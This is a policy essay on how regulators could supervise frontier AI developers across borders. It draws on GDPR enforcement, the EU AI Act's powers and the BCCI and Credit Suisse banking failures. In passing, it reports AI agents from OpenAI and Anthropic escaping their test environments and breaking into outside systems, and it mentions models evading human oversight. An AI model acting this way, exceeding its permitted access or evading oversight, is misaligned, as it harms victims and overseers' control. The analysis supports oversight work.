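The GDPR gives most companies a lead regulator, the data protection authority of the country where the company has its main establishment, usually its European headquarters. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board, which includes every member state's authority. The board normally decides by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must follow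 its decision. In an emergency, another authority can act alone in its own country for up to three months.

A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so any national authority can act against it without waiting for another.

### Italy and ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023, the Italian data protection authority, known as the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT from California four months earlier. The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for collecting it to train models, and did not check users' ages. Ten days before the order, a bug showed some users the titles of other people's chats.

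OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day. In April the Garante listed the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after making enough of them. OpenAI explained more clearly how it trained its models, let Europeans object to the use of their data for training, and asked Italian users to confirm their age. The Garante got these changes in four weeks without testing a model or visiting a data centre.

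Authorities in other countries were also receiving complaints about ChatGPT, so the board set up a task force on 13 April 2023 to help them share information. The task force could not give OpenAI orders, and it published its preliminary views in May 2024.

On 15 February 2024, OpenAI's Irish subsidiary became responsible for European users' data, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission became the lead authority for the company's conduct from that date. Regulators in Italy and other member states could still pursue earlier conduct.

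It is debatable whether an AI developer run from San Francisco should benefit from the lead-authority rule. Two days before OpenAI's change, the board had adopted an opinion that a European headquarters counts as a main establishment only if the company makes its decisions about personal data there and has the power to carry them out. A developer's most important decision about personal data is probably what to train its models on, and its managers in California are likely to make it. If regulators applied the opinion strictly, a developer with several European offices might have no lead authority.

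The Garante finished its own case in November 2024 and announced a fine of €15 million in December. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing an adequate legal basis, and had failed to report the March 2023 leak. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign and sent its file to Ireland in case any violations were continuing. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate because it was nearly 20 times the company's Italian revenue in the period concerned. A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

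The emergency order led OpenAI to change ChatGPT within a month, partly because the company wanted to return to Italy. The full investigation ended in a fine, which a court overturned. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, which had replied that it did not operate in Italy and was not subject to European law.

### Is Ireland too slow or too lenient?

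Google, Meta, Apple and TikTok all have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's data protection commission leads many of the largest cases. Critics accuse it of being too lenient with companies that the country depends on. Ten companies pay more than half of Ireland's corporation tax. The commission is legally independent, but the government funds it and chooses its three commissioners. In 2025 the government appointed a former Meta lobbyist as one of them.

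The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98 per cent of the major European cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. Two finished cases support the charge of leniency as well as the charge of slowness:

| Case | Irish investigation began | Fine in Ireland's draft | Final fine after other authorities objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, information given to users | December 2018 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million, September 2021 |
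| Meta, transfers of Facebook data to the United States | August 2020 | None | €1.2 billion, May 2023 |

Each case took about 33 months.

The Irish commission disputes such counts because they leave out complaints that it settles without a formal decision. It has also imposed about €4 billion in fines, more than half the total under the GDPR, though it has collected very little because the companies have appealed. It has sometimes moved quickly on AI. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after the commission complained that it had received too little information. In August 2024 the commission went to court to stop the social network X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed within days to suspend the practice, which made the commission one of the few outside overseers to have interfered with the training of a frontier model.

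The two fines in the table also suggest that the other authorities can correct a lead authority that is too lenient. They can do little about a slow one, because they cannot object until it shares a draft decision. A new EU regulation addresses this by normally limiting investigations to 15 months, with up to 12 more for complex cases, but it will not apply until 2027.

### The AI Office's powers

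The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. General-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, can perform many different tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

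According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 88*, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties, and it must give the work to its AI Office. The main powers and duties are in six articles.

| Article | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | A developer outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before offering a model there | The representative keeps documents and answers questions, but has no say over the model |
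| 88 | The Commission alone supervises developers of general-purpose models | National authorities can only ask it to act |
| 91 | It can demand documents and information | The request must state its purpose and legal basis |
| 92 | It can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so | It must need the test to check compliance or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | It can require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | It can require safeguards against a systemic risk only if a test has raised serious concern |
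| 101 | It can fine the developer | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI got a new regulator under the GDPR when it made its Irish subsidiary responsible for users' data. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a developer that moved its representative from Dublin to Paris would still answer to the same office in Brussels. This removes a country's incentive to attract developers with lenient supervision.

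Suppose the AI Office suspects that a new Claude model can break into hospital computers. It first asks Anthropic for its test results. If those are inconclusive, the office can run its own tests through the same kind of connection that customers use or, if necessary, with the model's source code. The detailed rules for these tests took effect only on 10 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. If the tests confirm the danger, the office can order Anthropic to add safeguards or take the model off the European market. Anthropic can offer binding commitments instead, and it can challenge a decision in the EU's courts.

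This is a careful procedure for a disputed judgement about a model, but there is no separate emergency procedure like the one Italy used against ChatGPT. Article 93 does not give the office a general power to approve models before release.

Fines are much larger in the EU than in the American states. If a developer's worldwide turnover was €20 billion in 2026 and the Commission fined it in 2027, the maximum would be 3 per cent, or €600 million. That is more than 200 times the highest penalty per violation in New York or Illinois. The €15 million figure matters only to developers with a turnover below €500 million. Because the calculation uses the previous year's turnover, the maximum fine is a smaller share of current sales for a company that is growing fast. If the developer's turnover tripled to €60 billion in 2027, the maximum fine would equal less than four days of sales, and losing the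 European market would hurt it far more.

The Commission could not use these powers over model developers until 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

### What national authorities still supervise

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built with one. It originally assigned supervision of most systems to national authorities. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, moved some of this work to the EU's AI Office. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office now also supervises systems built by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, and systems that are part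 of very large online platforms or search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for police, border control, courts and financial institutions.

A single model can therefore have several supervisors, depending on who uses it and for what:

| Model or system | Supervisor under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Claude, as a general-purpose model | AI Office |
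| Anthropic's own Claude chatbot | AI Office |
| Google's AI features in Google Search | AI Office |
| A French shop's customer service built on Claude | French authority |
| A German bank's credit scoring built on Claude | German financial supervisor |

If any of these uses personal data, a data protection authority may also be involved. Italy has therefore lost less power than Article 88 alone suggests. It cannot order OpenAI to withdraw a model for being good at hacking, but it could still object to how OpenAI handles Italians' data.

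National authorities can also ask the AI Office to investigate a system that only the office may supervise. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. This is a weaker check than the GDPR's, because no board of national authorities can overrule the office if it declines.

Much of the work left to the member states has not begun. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. National authorities took on one new task on 2 December 2026, when the EU banned systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. They and the AI Office both enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times (2026).

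### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers three weeks after gaining them, when it requested information from providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, a Saturday. That may be the date of the announcement, because Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, posted about the requests that weekend.

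More than 30 companies received the letters, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models were asked about safety, and about 20 were asked about copyright and training data. The recipients included Chinese companies as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, testing by outside experts, and monitoring of models after release. The office also sent guidance on how the outside testing should work, so the letters helped set a standard as well as check compliance.

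OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin, citing Euronews. On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions about the break-ins. Virkkunen said the office was still analysing the first answers and could open formal investigations later, according to ECO. By early December there was no public sign that the office had tested a model itself, ordered a change or imposed a fine under the rules for models.

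Four months is not long for a new regulator, and asking questions first is sensible. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, had already complained in the summer that Europe too often learned of problems from the companies themselves. He wanted the office to access the models and test them independently, according to Key4biz's *AI Act e obblighi di trasparenza*.

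### Models that are still in testing

The break-ins also raised the question of whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated this as the first test of the new rules. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the act does not apply to models still in testing. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, so on this reading its duties under the act might never have begun.

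A Commission official offered a compromise, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as it believes happened with Hugging Face.

The exemption depends on whether the company has placed the model on the market, not on where the model goes, which weakens the Commission's case. A company places a model on the market by supplying it to others as part of its business, and OpenAI did not supply this one to anyone. The Commission has a better argument in the last sentence of the exemption, which excludes testing "in real world conditions", because the agents attacked a real company. OpenAI could answer that this phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory, and that it had planned to keep its agents off the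 internet.

The act's preamble does not settle the matter either. One sentence would apply the relevant duties to models with systemic risk in every case, but the next excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release.

The word "only" could matter for internal use. If a company uses an unreleased model to write much of its software, the model is used for ordinary work as well as research, so the exemption may not cover it. The developer could still argue that it has not placed the model on the market.

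The Commission has clearer authority over models already on sale. It can ask how the developer tested them and whether the test environment was secure, because developers of models with systemic risk have a duty to test them. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, and it may learn this before training ends. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, and its safety chapter calls for developers to assess risks throughout a model's development.

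The courts may have to decide how far the exemption goes. Even if they accept the official's reading, the rules would apply only once the model had escaped. The AI Office could punish careless testing that led to a break-in, but it might not be able to stop such testing before a break-in happened.

### Reporting incidents to Brussels

Developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice turns this into deadlines, which start when the developer learns that its model was involved:

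| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A break-in can therefore qualify without injuring anyone, whereas most parts of the American states' definition require an injury. If the act covers the 2026 tests, OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was due by 25 July, because on 20 July the company had linked its agents to the attack. According to a Commission official quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their break-ins before announcing them, which in OpenAI's case means by 21 July.

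The Medicare break-in shows a gap in the system, because the AI Act does not oblige the AI Office to warn a foreign government. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, so a report to Brussels could have been due by 17 August, 24 days before the company wrote to Australia. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI sent one or whether the Commission thinks the rule covered a victim outside Europe. Even if OpenAI did send a report, Australia might have learned nothing from it.

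Developers can also report only the problems they have noticed, and Virkkunen acknowledged in November that they sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which may bring in cases that managers have missed or kept quiet, but not incidents that nobody in the company knows about.

### Staff and outside experts

In mid-2026, shortly before enforcement began, 40 of the 140 people at the European Commission's AI Office worked on safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The office planned at the time to add 38 people to monitor companies, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. If all 38 worked on safety, the office would have 78 safety staff, or about eight for each of the roughly ten companies that received safety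 questions. By comparison, METR alone has six people inside Anthropic.

Eight people could review a developer's documents and check some of its tests, but not watch every important training run, even if the law let them. Unlike the American states, though, the office can pool the expertise of 27 countries and send each developer one set of questions.

A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office and can alert it to systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The panel held a special meeting in October on models that had escaped control. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has also hired METR and other specialists to help its officials recognise models that may evade human oversight.

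The same small group of specialists often advises both the Commission and the developers. METR now works for the Commission and inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn, a member of the panel, co-founded Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four assessors. The Commission publishes the panel members' declarations of interest, and these ties are not evidence of bias. But the office should not let advisers judge their own organisations' work, and it needs enough experts of its own to question their advice.

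### Political independence

EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent of governments. The AI Office lacks this protection because it is part of the Commission, whose members also negotiate trade agreements and promote European industry. A commissioner could hesitate to restrict an American model during a tariff dispute, and outsiders might not know why.

EU regulators face pressure from the United States. Large EU fines on American technology companies have irritated Donald Trump, as KIRO 7 noted. In December 2025 the American government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States. An official considering an order against OpenAI would have reason to take this pressure into account.

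The Commission also has a conflict of interest in the other direction. Virkkunen told TVN24 that the top priority was to speed up the development of European models, so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones. If the Commission withdrew Claude from the market, a European competitor such as Mistral could benefit. The Commission might have good safety reasons for the withdrawal, but Anthropic would certainly raise the benefit to Mistral in court.

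The EU's courts can cancel a decision or change a fine, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. Neither power helps much if the AI Office does too little. A court usually needs a decision to review, and Parliament is unlikely to dismiss every commissioner over the office's failure to test a model. An independent agency would be better protected from trade negotiators, though Ireland's data protection commission is legally independent and people have still been suspicious of its motives.

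### Nothing to inspect in Europe

Most of a frontier model's training happens outside the EU. For AI systems, the 2026 amendments let the AI Office enter business premises, copy records and question staff, but only at sites in the EU. The separate rules for models give the Office no express right to enter a site.

The office could therefore visit Anthropic's premises in Dublin to investigate the Claude chatbot, but a suspected breach of the rules for the underlying model would not be enough to justify a visit. The two investigations might overlap, since the amendments let the office use what it finds on such a visit for any purpose under the AI Act. Staff in Dublin may also be able to open files stored in California. Whether an inspector could make them do so would depend on the company's systems and probably on the outcome of another legal dispute.

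Even the Norwegian data centre at Tydal is outside the Union. Norway usually adopts EU market rules through the European Economic Area, but if it did so here, the office would still lack access to most of Anthropic's computing.

The office can test a finished model over the internet as easily from Brussels as from San Francisco, and it can demand internal records as a condition of selling the model in Europe. It has more trouble checking whether those records are complete. The company could leave runs out of a log it sends from California, and comparing the log with the activity of the chips would require access to American data centres. The office would need consent from Anthropic and the data centres' operators, and perhaps also from the American government, which in June forbade Anthropic to let foreigners use two of its models.

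## Home and host supervisors: the collapse of the bank BCCI

Bank supervisors have long faced the same problem as the AI Office, which is how to check a company that keeps most of its records abroad. They divide the work between a home supervisor, which oversees the whole banking group, and host supervisors, which oversee its offices in their own countries. The failure of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI), which operated for 19 years without an effective home supervisor, did much to shape the present rules.

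### A bank without a home

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded BCCI in 1972. Luxembourg chartered its holding company and one of its two main banks, and the Cayman Islands chartered the other. BCCI did little business in either place. Its managers ran it largely from London, according to *The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 report on BCCI by US senators John Kerry and Hank Brown.

BCCI's Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries and its Cayman bank had 63 in 28 countries, according to Hansard (1992), the record of British parliamentary debates. Other subsidiaries and affiliates had 255 offices. Luxembourg's supervisor estimated that 98 per cent of the group's activities were outside its jurisdiction. The Cayman authorities barely supervised the banks they licensed, which was why many banks went there. The Bank of England, then Britain's bank supervisor, regarded BCCI as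 a foreign bank and left the leading role to Luxembourg.

The Bank of England had distrusted BCCI from the start. It stopped BCCI from opening more British branches in 1978 and refused it full banking status in 1980. In 1982 it tried to make BCCI incorporate in Britain, which would have put the Bank of England in charge, but Abedi refused, according to The Independent. When Luxembourg suggested much the same in 1985, the Bank of England discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its directors, later explained that a supervisor takes the lead only for an organisation it believes it can regulate.

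That December, Bank of England examiners spent a week at BCCI's London offices. One of them wrote afterwards that the real head office occupied six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street, where Abedi and his colleagues managed $15 billion. The examiner concluded that the Bank of England was in effect BCCI's main supervisor, but proposed offering BCCI a better British licence if it moved its head office staff elsewhere. The move would have relieved the Bank of England of the problem without giving BCCI a supervisor.

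### Two auditors and a late college

Supervisors who see only part of a bank can sometimes rely on an auditor who sees all of it, but BCCI also split its audit between two firms. Ernst & Whinney audited the Luxembourg bank, while Price Waterhouse audited the Cayman bank and the group's treasury, according to The Independent. Neither firm had the right to examine the whole group until Price Waterhouse took over the worldwide audit in 1987.

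Even Price Waterhouse was a set of separate national partnerships. The American partnership later told the senators that it knew nothing about the worldwide audit, and the British partnership refused their subpoena, citing British confidentiality law. BCCI had also lent money to two of the firm's Caribbean partnerships, which gave those auditors a conflict of interest.

Luxembourg could not persuade any other country to take the lead in supervising BCCI, so it pressed for a supervisory college, a standing group of the regulators of one cross-border company. The college was formed in 1987 but did not meet until April 1988. The Independent reports that it included supervisors from eight countries, but that may be a later total, because at the first meeting the members were still discussing whether to admit Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands. The Cayman authority, which had licensed one of BCCI's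 two main banks, was therefore absent.

Four BCCI managers and three Price Waterhouse partners attended the meeting. They discussed enormous loans to a few customers, including shareholders of First American, a Washington bank that BCCI secretly controlled. The supervisors did not ask for a plan or a timetable to reduce the loans. Swaleh Naqvi, who was taking over from Abedi, argued that a larger college would be unmanageable. This was a fair point, but he also had reason to keep the Americans out of it. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had approved the purchase of First American's parent company after assurances that BCCI was not behind it, and the loans suggested that it was.

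A year later, Price Waterhouse told the college that some of the largest borrowers were not even paying interest. Neither the Bank of England nor Luxembourg made any specific demands, and the auditors approved the accounts again. Supervisors could share bad news in the college, but no member was responsible for acting on it.

### From rescue to closure

In April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported to the Bank of England that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful". The Bank of England supported a rescue instead of closing BCCI. Under the rescue, the government of Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family had billions at stake in the bank, would provide $1.2 billion and guarantee the bank's losses. Nobody told the depositors how bad the bank's condition was. BCCI's headquarters and records moved to Abu Dhabi, where American and British investigators later struggled to get the records.

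The Bank of England also withheld information about the First American loans when the Federal Reserve asked for it. According to *The Regulators*, this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months. The Federal Reserve learned of the loans from Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, who had obtained some of the audit reports. The senators credit Morgenthau, who was not part of the college, with bringing about BCCI's exposure.

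In June 1991 another Price Waterhouse report described large-scale fraud, and the Bank of England decided to close BCCI. On 5 July it obtained a court order in London, while Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands took similar action. Supervisors elsewhere followed at once or soon afterwards, and several sent staff to an emergency unit in London, according to the Bank of England's *Banking Act report for 1991/92* (1992).

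Supervisors who had avoided responsibility for BCCI for years closed it in many countries at almost the same time. They could coordinate the closure more easily because they now agreed on the facts and each could use its ordinary legal powers at home.

How much depositors got back depended on where they had banked. Britain's deposit protection scheme covered sterling deposits at British offices, so a customer in Lagos could not claim from it. Supervisors had closed the bank together, but its creditors did not share a common set of rules, so the Basel Committee's *The insolvency liquidation of a multinational bank* (1992) used the case to compare the insolvency laws of Luxembourg, Britain and the United States.

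### What Bingham found

The British government asked a senior judge, Lord Justice Bingham, to examine how British authorities had supervised BCCI. According to the chancellor's statement in Hansard, his October 1992 report found no cover-up or bad faith, but concluded that the Bank of England had relied on Luxembourg for too long and had not pursued warnings hard enough.

Extracts in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI* (1992) show how this happened inside the Bank of England. Early in 1990 Price Waterhouse twice told Roger Barnes, the Bank's head of banking supervision, that it doubted BCCI's honesty. Barnes barely reacted to the first warning, which Bingham put down to "a rooted unwillingness to believe ill of BCCI". After the second, Barnes did not tell the board of outside experts that advised the Bank, and Bingham called this a misjudgement. Bingham also thought the Bank had exaggerated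 the legal conditions it had to meet before it could act, and had relied too heavily on the auditors. The Independent reported that, despite these criticisms, the Bank's deputy governor said nobody would resign.

Kerry and Brown were harsher, writing that the Bank of England had inadvertently become a partner in a cover-up. They disagree with Bingham partly about how to judge a supervisor's silence. Supervisors have a real reason to keep their doubts about a bank quiet, because a public warning can destroy it by making customers rush to withdraw their money. But BCCI went on taking deposits for 15 months after the April report. An AI supervisor would have less excuse for secrecy, because announcing that a model is dangerous does not make it more dangerous unless the announcement explains how to misuse it.

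Bingham thought the most important lesson was that the law should forbid corporate structures that prevent supervisors from seeing how a bank does business. He also wanted European law to require a bank to have its head office in the country where it was incorporated, and British law to require auditors to report relevant information to the supervisor. The government accepted all his recommendations.

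### The four standards of 1992

The Basel Committee, in which bank supervisors from different countries agree on common standards, had already responded that July. Its *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) set out four rules, each addressing a weakness in the supervision of BCCI.

| Standard | What had gone wrong at BCCI |
|---|---|
| A capable home supervisor oversees the whole group | Luxembourg could supervise about 2 per cent of the business, and the Cayman Islands did almost nothing |
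| The home and host supervisors both consent before a bank opens an office abroad | BCCI spread to dozens of countries with no effective home supervisor to restrain it |
| The home supervisor can collect information from the bank's foreign offices | Luxembourg had no right to obtain BCCI's records in London |
| A host that finds these standards unmet can restrict the bank or keep it out | The Bank of England distrusted BCCI's structure but let it continue taking deposits |

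The home supervisor has to verify the group's figures, for example by inspecting its offices, and must be able to forbid a structure that hinders supervision. If the usual division of duties does not suit a particular bank, either supervisor must raise the matter. If neither does, both are taken to have accepted the usual division, so a host can no longer claim afterwards that it thought another country was in charge.

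The fourth standard requires a host to judge the home supervisor's legal powers, methods and past behaviour. If the home supervisor falls short and is not trying to improve, the host should normally keep the bank out. The host may admit the bank under restrictions, but must then supervise the local offices itself as though they were a separate bank.

These standards had no legal force of their own, and the committee left most information sharing to case-by-case agreements. *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), an article in an American law journal, argued that the standards left gaps and would not significantly improve regulation. Supervisors had trouble applying them, and the Basel Committee's *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (1996) made 29 recommendations for dealing with the problems. The committee has since replaced the 1992 text, but its current principles still require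 supervision of the whole banking group and cooperation between home and host supervisors.

The United States put similar ideas into law with a 1991 act. It barred new foreign banks from entering unless a home supervisor oversaw the whole group, and it let federal regulators shut down a foreign bank's American business if that business was unsafe. A host country with a large market could therefore enforce the standard without waiting for a treaty.

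### How a supervisory college works now

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 group of large economies called for supervisory colleges for all major cross-border banks. The home supervisor chairs the college and invites host supervisors from countries where the bank has important business. A small core group usually does most of the detailed work, and a larger group meets less often. This arrangement partly answers Naqvi's objection.

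The members sign agreements about what information they may share and how they must protect it. They compare their assessments of the bank and coordinate inspections. If the bank's London office trades bonds that its head office manages from Zurich, British and Swiss examiners can look at the business together instead of each seeing only part of it. For the largest banks, a separate crisis management group plans how the authorities would work together to rescue the bank or wind it up.

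Most supervisory colleges cannot give a bank orders. Their members discuss a problem, and each then uses its own powers. EU law goes further. It requires supervisors to seek joint decisions on some matters, such as how much capital a group needs, and lets the European Banking Authority settle certain disputes between them.

### Credit Suisse

Credit Suisse failed in March 2023 although its home supervisor, the Swiss regulator FINMA, had found many of its problems. According to its own review, FINMA carried out 108 on-site inspections at the bank between 2018 and 2022. These led to 382 demands for improvement, and FINMA rated the risk as high or critical in 113 of them. But scandals continued, and in 2021 the bank lost about $5.5 billion when one client, the investment firm Archegos, collapsed.

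FINMA could order changes and restrict the bank's business, but it had no power to fine it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry mainly blamed the bank's managers, but also criticised FINMA for a 2017 concession that made the bank's capital look stronger than it was. A home supervisor may be reluctant to act against a company that matters so much to its country, even when it has the evidence.

Customers withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits from Credit Suisse in the last three months of 2022. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for UBS, the other large Swiss bank, to buy it for 3 billion francs, and used emergency law to bypass a shareholder vote. The crisis management group, which included British and American authorities, had prepared a different plan that would have turned some of the bank's debt into shares. The Swiss authorities consulted their foreign colleagues but were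 free to set the plan aside.

The host supervisors had mainly protected their own countries. Since 2016 the United States had required the largest foreign banks to put their American subsidiaries under a separate holding company with its own capital. American and British supervisors did not fine Credit Suisse over its dealings with Archegos until July 2023, after UBS had taken over the bank. They could have restricted Credit Suisse's business in New York and London much earlier, but they had no power to replace its managers in Zurich.

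### A college for Anthropic

An AI college would first need a home supervisor. Delaware is in much the same position with Anthropic as Luxembourg was with BCCI, because it chartered a company that does its main work elsewhere. California has the headquarters and receives some safety reports, but it cannot negotiate for the country on national security. Only the federal government has authority over both states, so the home supervisor should be a federal agency. The Commerce Department has testers in one office and, in another, export control officials who can stop a model. Congress could combine these abilities in a supervisor with a right to information from inside the company.

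Google DeepMind is a harder case because it is headquartered in London but belongs to Alphabet, a Delaware company run from California. The 1992 standards allow for this by distinguishing the home supervisor of a subsidiary from that of the whole group. Britain could supervise the laboratory in London while the United States supervised Alphabet. The two countries would need a written agreement about decisions that managers in both places share, such as a large training run.

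For Anthropic, the choice of hosts should depend on what each can contribute as well as on how much business the company does there.

| Host | Why it would join | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | A market of 27 countries and several Anthropic offices | Legal power to demand information and restrict a model |
| Britain | London office and a large market | The AI Security Institute's testers |
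| Norway | The computing site at Tydal | Access to the building and its electricity records |
| Australia | Customers and a government that has already dealt with an AI break-in | Reports from victims and its own cyber investigators |

Britain and the AI Office would belong in the core group. Norway would join discussions of computing sites, and Australia would join for incidents. A country with customers but little expertise could join the wider group, receive warnings and ask questions. Leaving small countries out entirely would repeat the mistake of the BCCI college, which did not include the Cayman Islands when it most needed their records.

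The college could share a list of large training runs and their locations, summaries of dangerous test results, and incident reports naming the affected countries. The home supervisor would hold the sensitive evidence behind these documents and let a few examiners from the core group read it in San Francisco. The college would not need to circulate model weights or training methods.

Suppose Anthropic declares that it will train a model partly in the United States and partly at Tydal. The American supervisor checks the plan, and Norwegian officials check that the site's electricity use is consistent with the plan. British and American testers then examine the finished model together. No single authority has to visit every site, and each authority's check can reveal mistakes in the others' information.

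A crisis plan would name one duty officer in each country and specify who could stop which activities. If an Anthropic agent broke into an Australian agency's computers, the home supervisor would order the company to stop the agent and preserve its records, then warn Australia's duty officer within hours. The members could rehearse the plan once a year with a fictional break-in that crossed several borders.

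### If the home supervisor is weak

Suppose the United States created a supervisor that approved everything Anthropic asked for. Under the fourth standard, host supervisors would examine whether the US supervisor could see internal tests, check them independently and halt a model. If it could not, they could bar Anthropic from offering new models in their countries until supervision improved.

A host that still wanted the models could try to supervise Anthropic's local business on its own. It could require a local subsidiary to serve customers from a data centre in the country, keep records there and employ people who could switch the model off. It could also bar the model from hospitals and power stations until its own testers had examined it.

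A host country has weaker protection against a foreign AI developer than against a foreign bank. A separately capitalised subsidiary keeps some of the bank's money in the country, where local creditors can reach it. But an AI agent being tested in California can attack a computer in Sydney even if Australia has banned the developer's products. Hosts therefore depend more on home supervision in AI than in banking, and have fewer ways to compensate when it is inadequate.

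The host supervisors would have the most leverage if they acted together. If the AI Office, Britain and Australia all refused to allow a new model until they had seen its internal tests, Anthropic would have a strong commercial reason to ask Washington for permission to share them. This would not work for a model that Anthropic planned to use only internally, unless the hosts also restricted Anthropic's existing products.

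### Recognition, an agency and a network

In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (2024), Caputo, Belfield and colleagues reported the conclusions of an expert meeting in Oxford. They proposed that Britain rely on credible safety assurances from foreign regulators where possible, but keep the power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. A developer would come under British law if its systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country.

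This resembles the division between home and host supervisors. Anthropic would not have to repeat the same test in every country, and Britain could focus its experts on doubtful cases. But the proposal needs a foreign regulator whose judgments Britain can trust. Britain has not passed the bill, and Caputo and colleagues concede that no state can build such a system alone. Ansari (2026) makes the same point about mutual recognition and shared certification bodies in *Beyond Training*.

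An international agency could help by checking the national regulators. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would begin by developing tests and common safeguards, then monitor whether countries complied, and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Countries without an approved system of regulation would not be allowed to import the most advanced chips.

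Belfield argues that this could be easier than controlling nuclear materials, because only five to ten companies could afford the largest training runs and just one to three companies control many steps of the chip supply chain. He acknowledges that the plan would make less sense if developers no longer needed such concentrated computing. The chip penalty would also work less well against the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, than against a country that imports its chips. Other countries make essential parts and machinery, but they would take a great economic risk by withholding these from the United States.

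Aviation offers a less ambitious model. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments supervise their airlines, but only individual countries can ground aircraft or impose other penalties. In 2021 the American aviation regulator decided that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards, and Mexican airlines could not add services to the United States until the American regulator restored Mexico's rating in 2023. An AI agency could likewise publish its findings about each national regulator and let host countries decide which models to restrict.

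For now, the closest thing to a college is a network of government testing bodies, which nine countries and the EU launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members compare methods and have tested models together, including AI agents. The network cannot demand access to a model, inspect a company or overrule a member government, and it is not organised around individual developers. Its members could still form a trial college for one willing company without creating a new international body.

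### Secrets, Washington and China

Governments that want their own companies to lead in AI may refuse to share what they know. Even the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve, which had worked together for decades, failed to share crucial evidence about BCCI. American export law makes sharing harder still, because British examiners might need a license from the United States before they saw anything in San Francisco.

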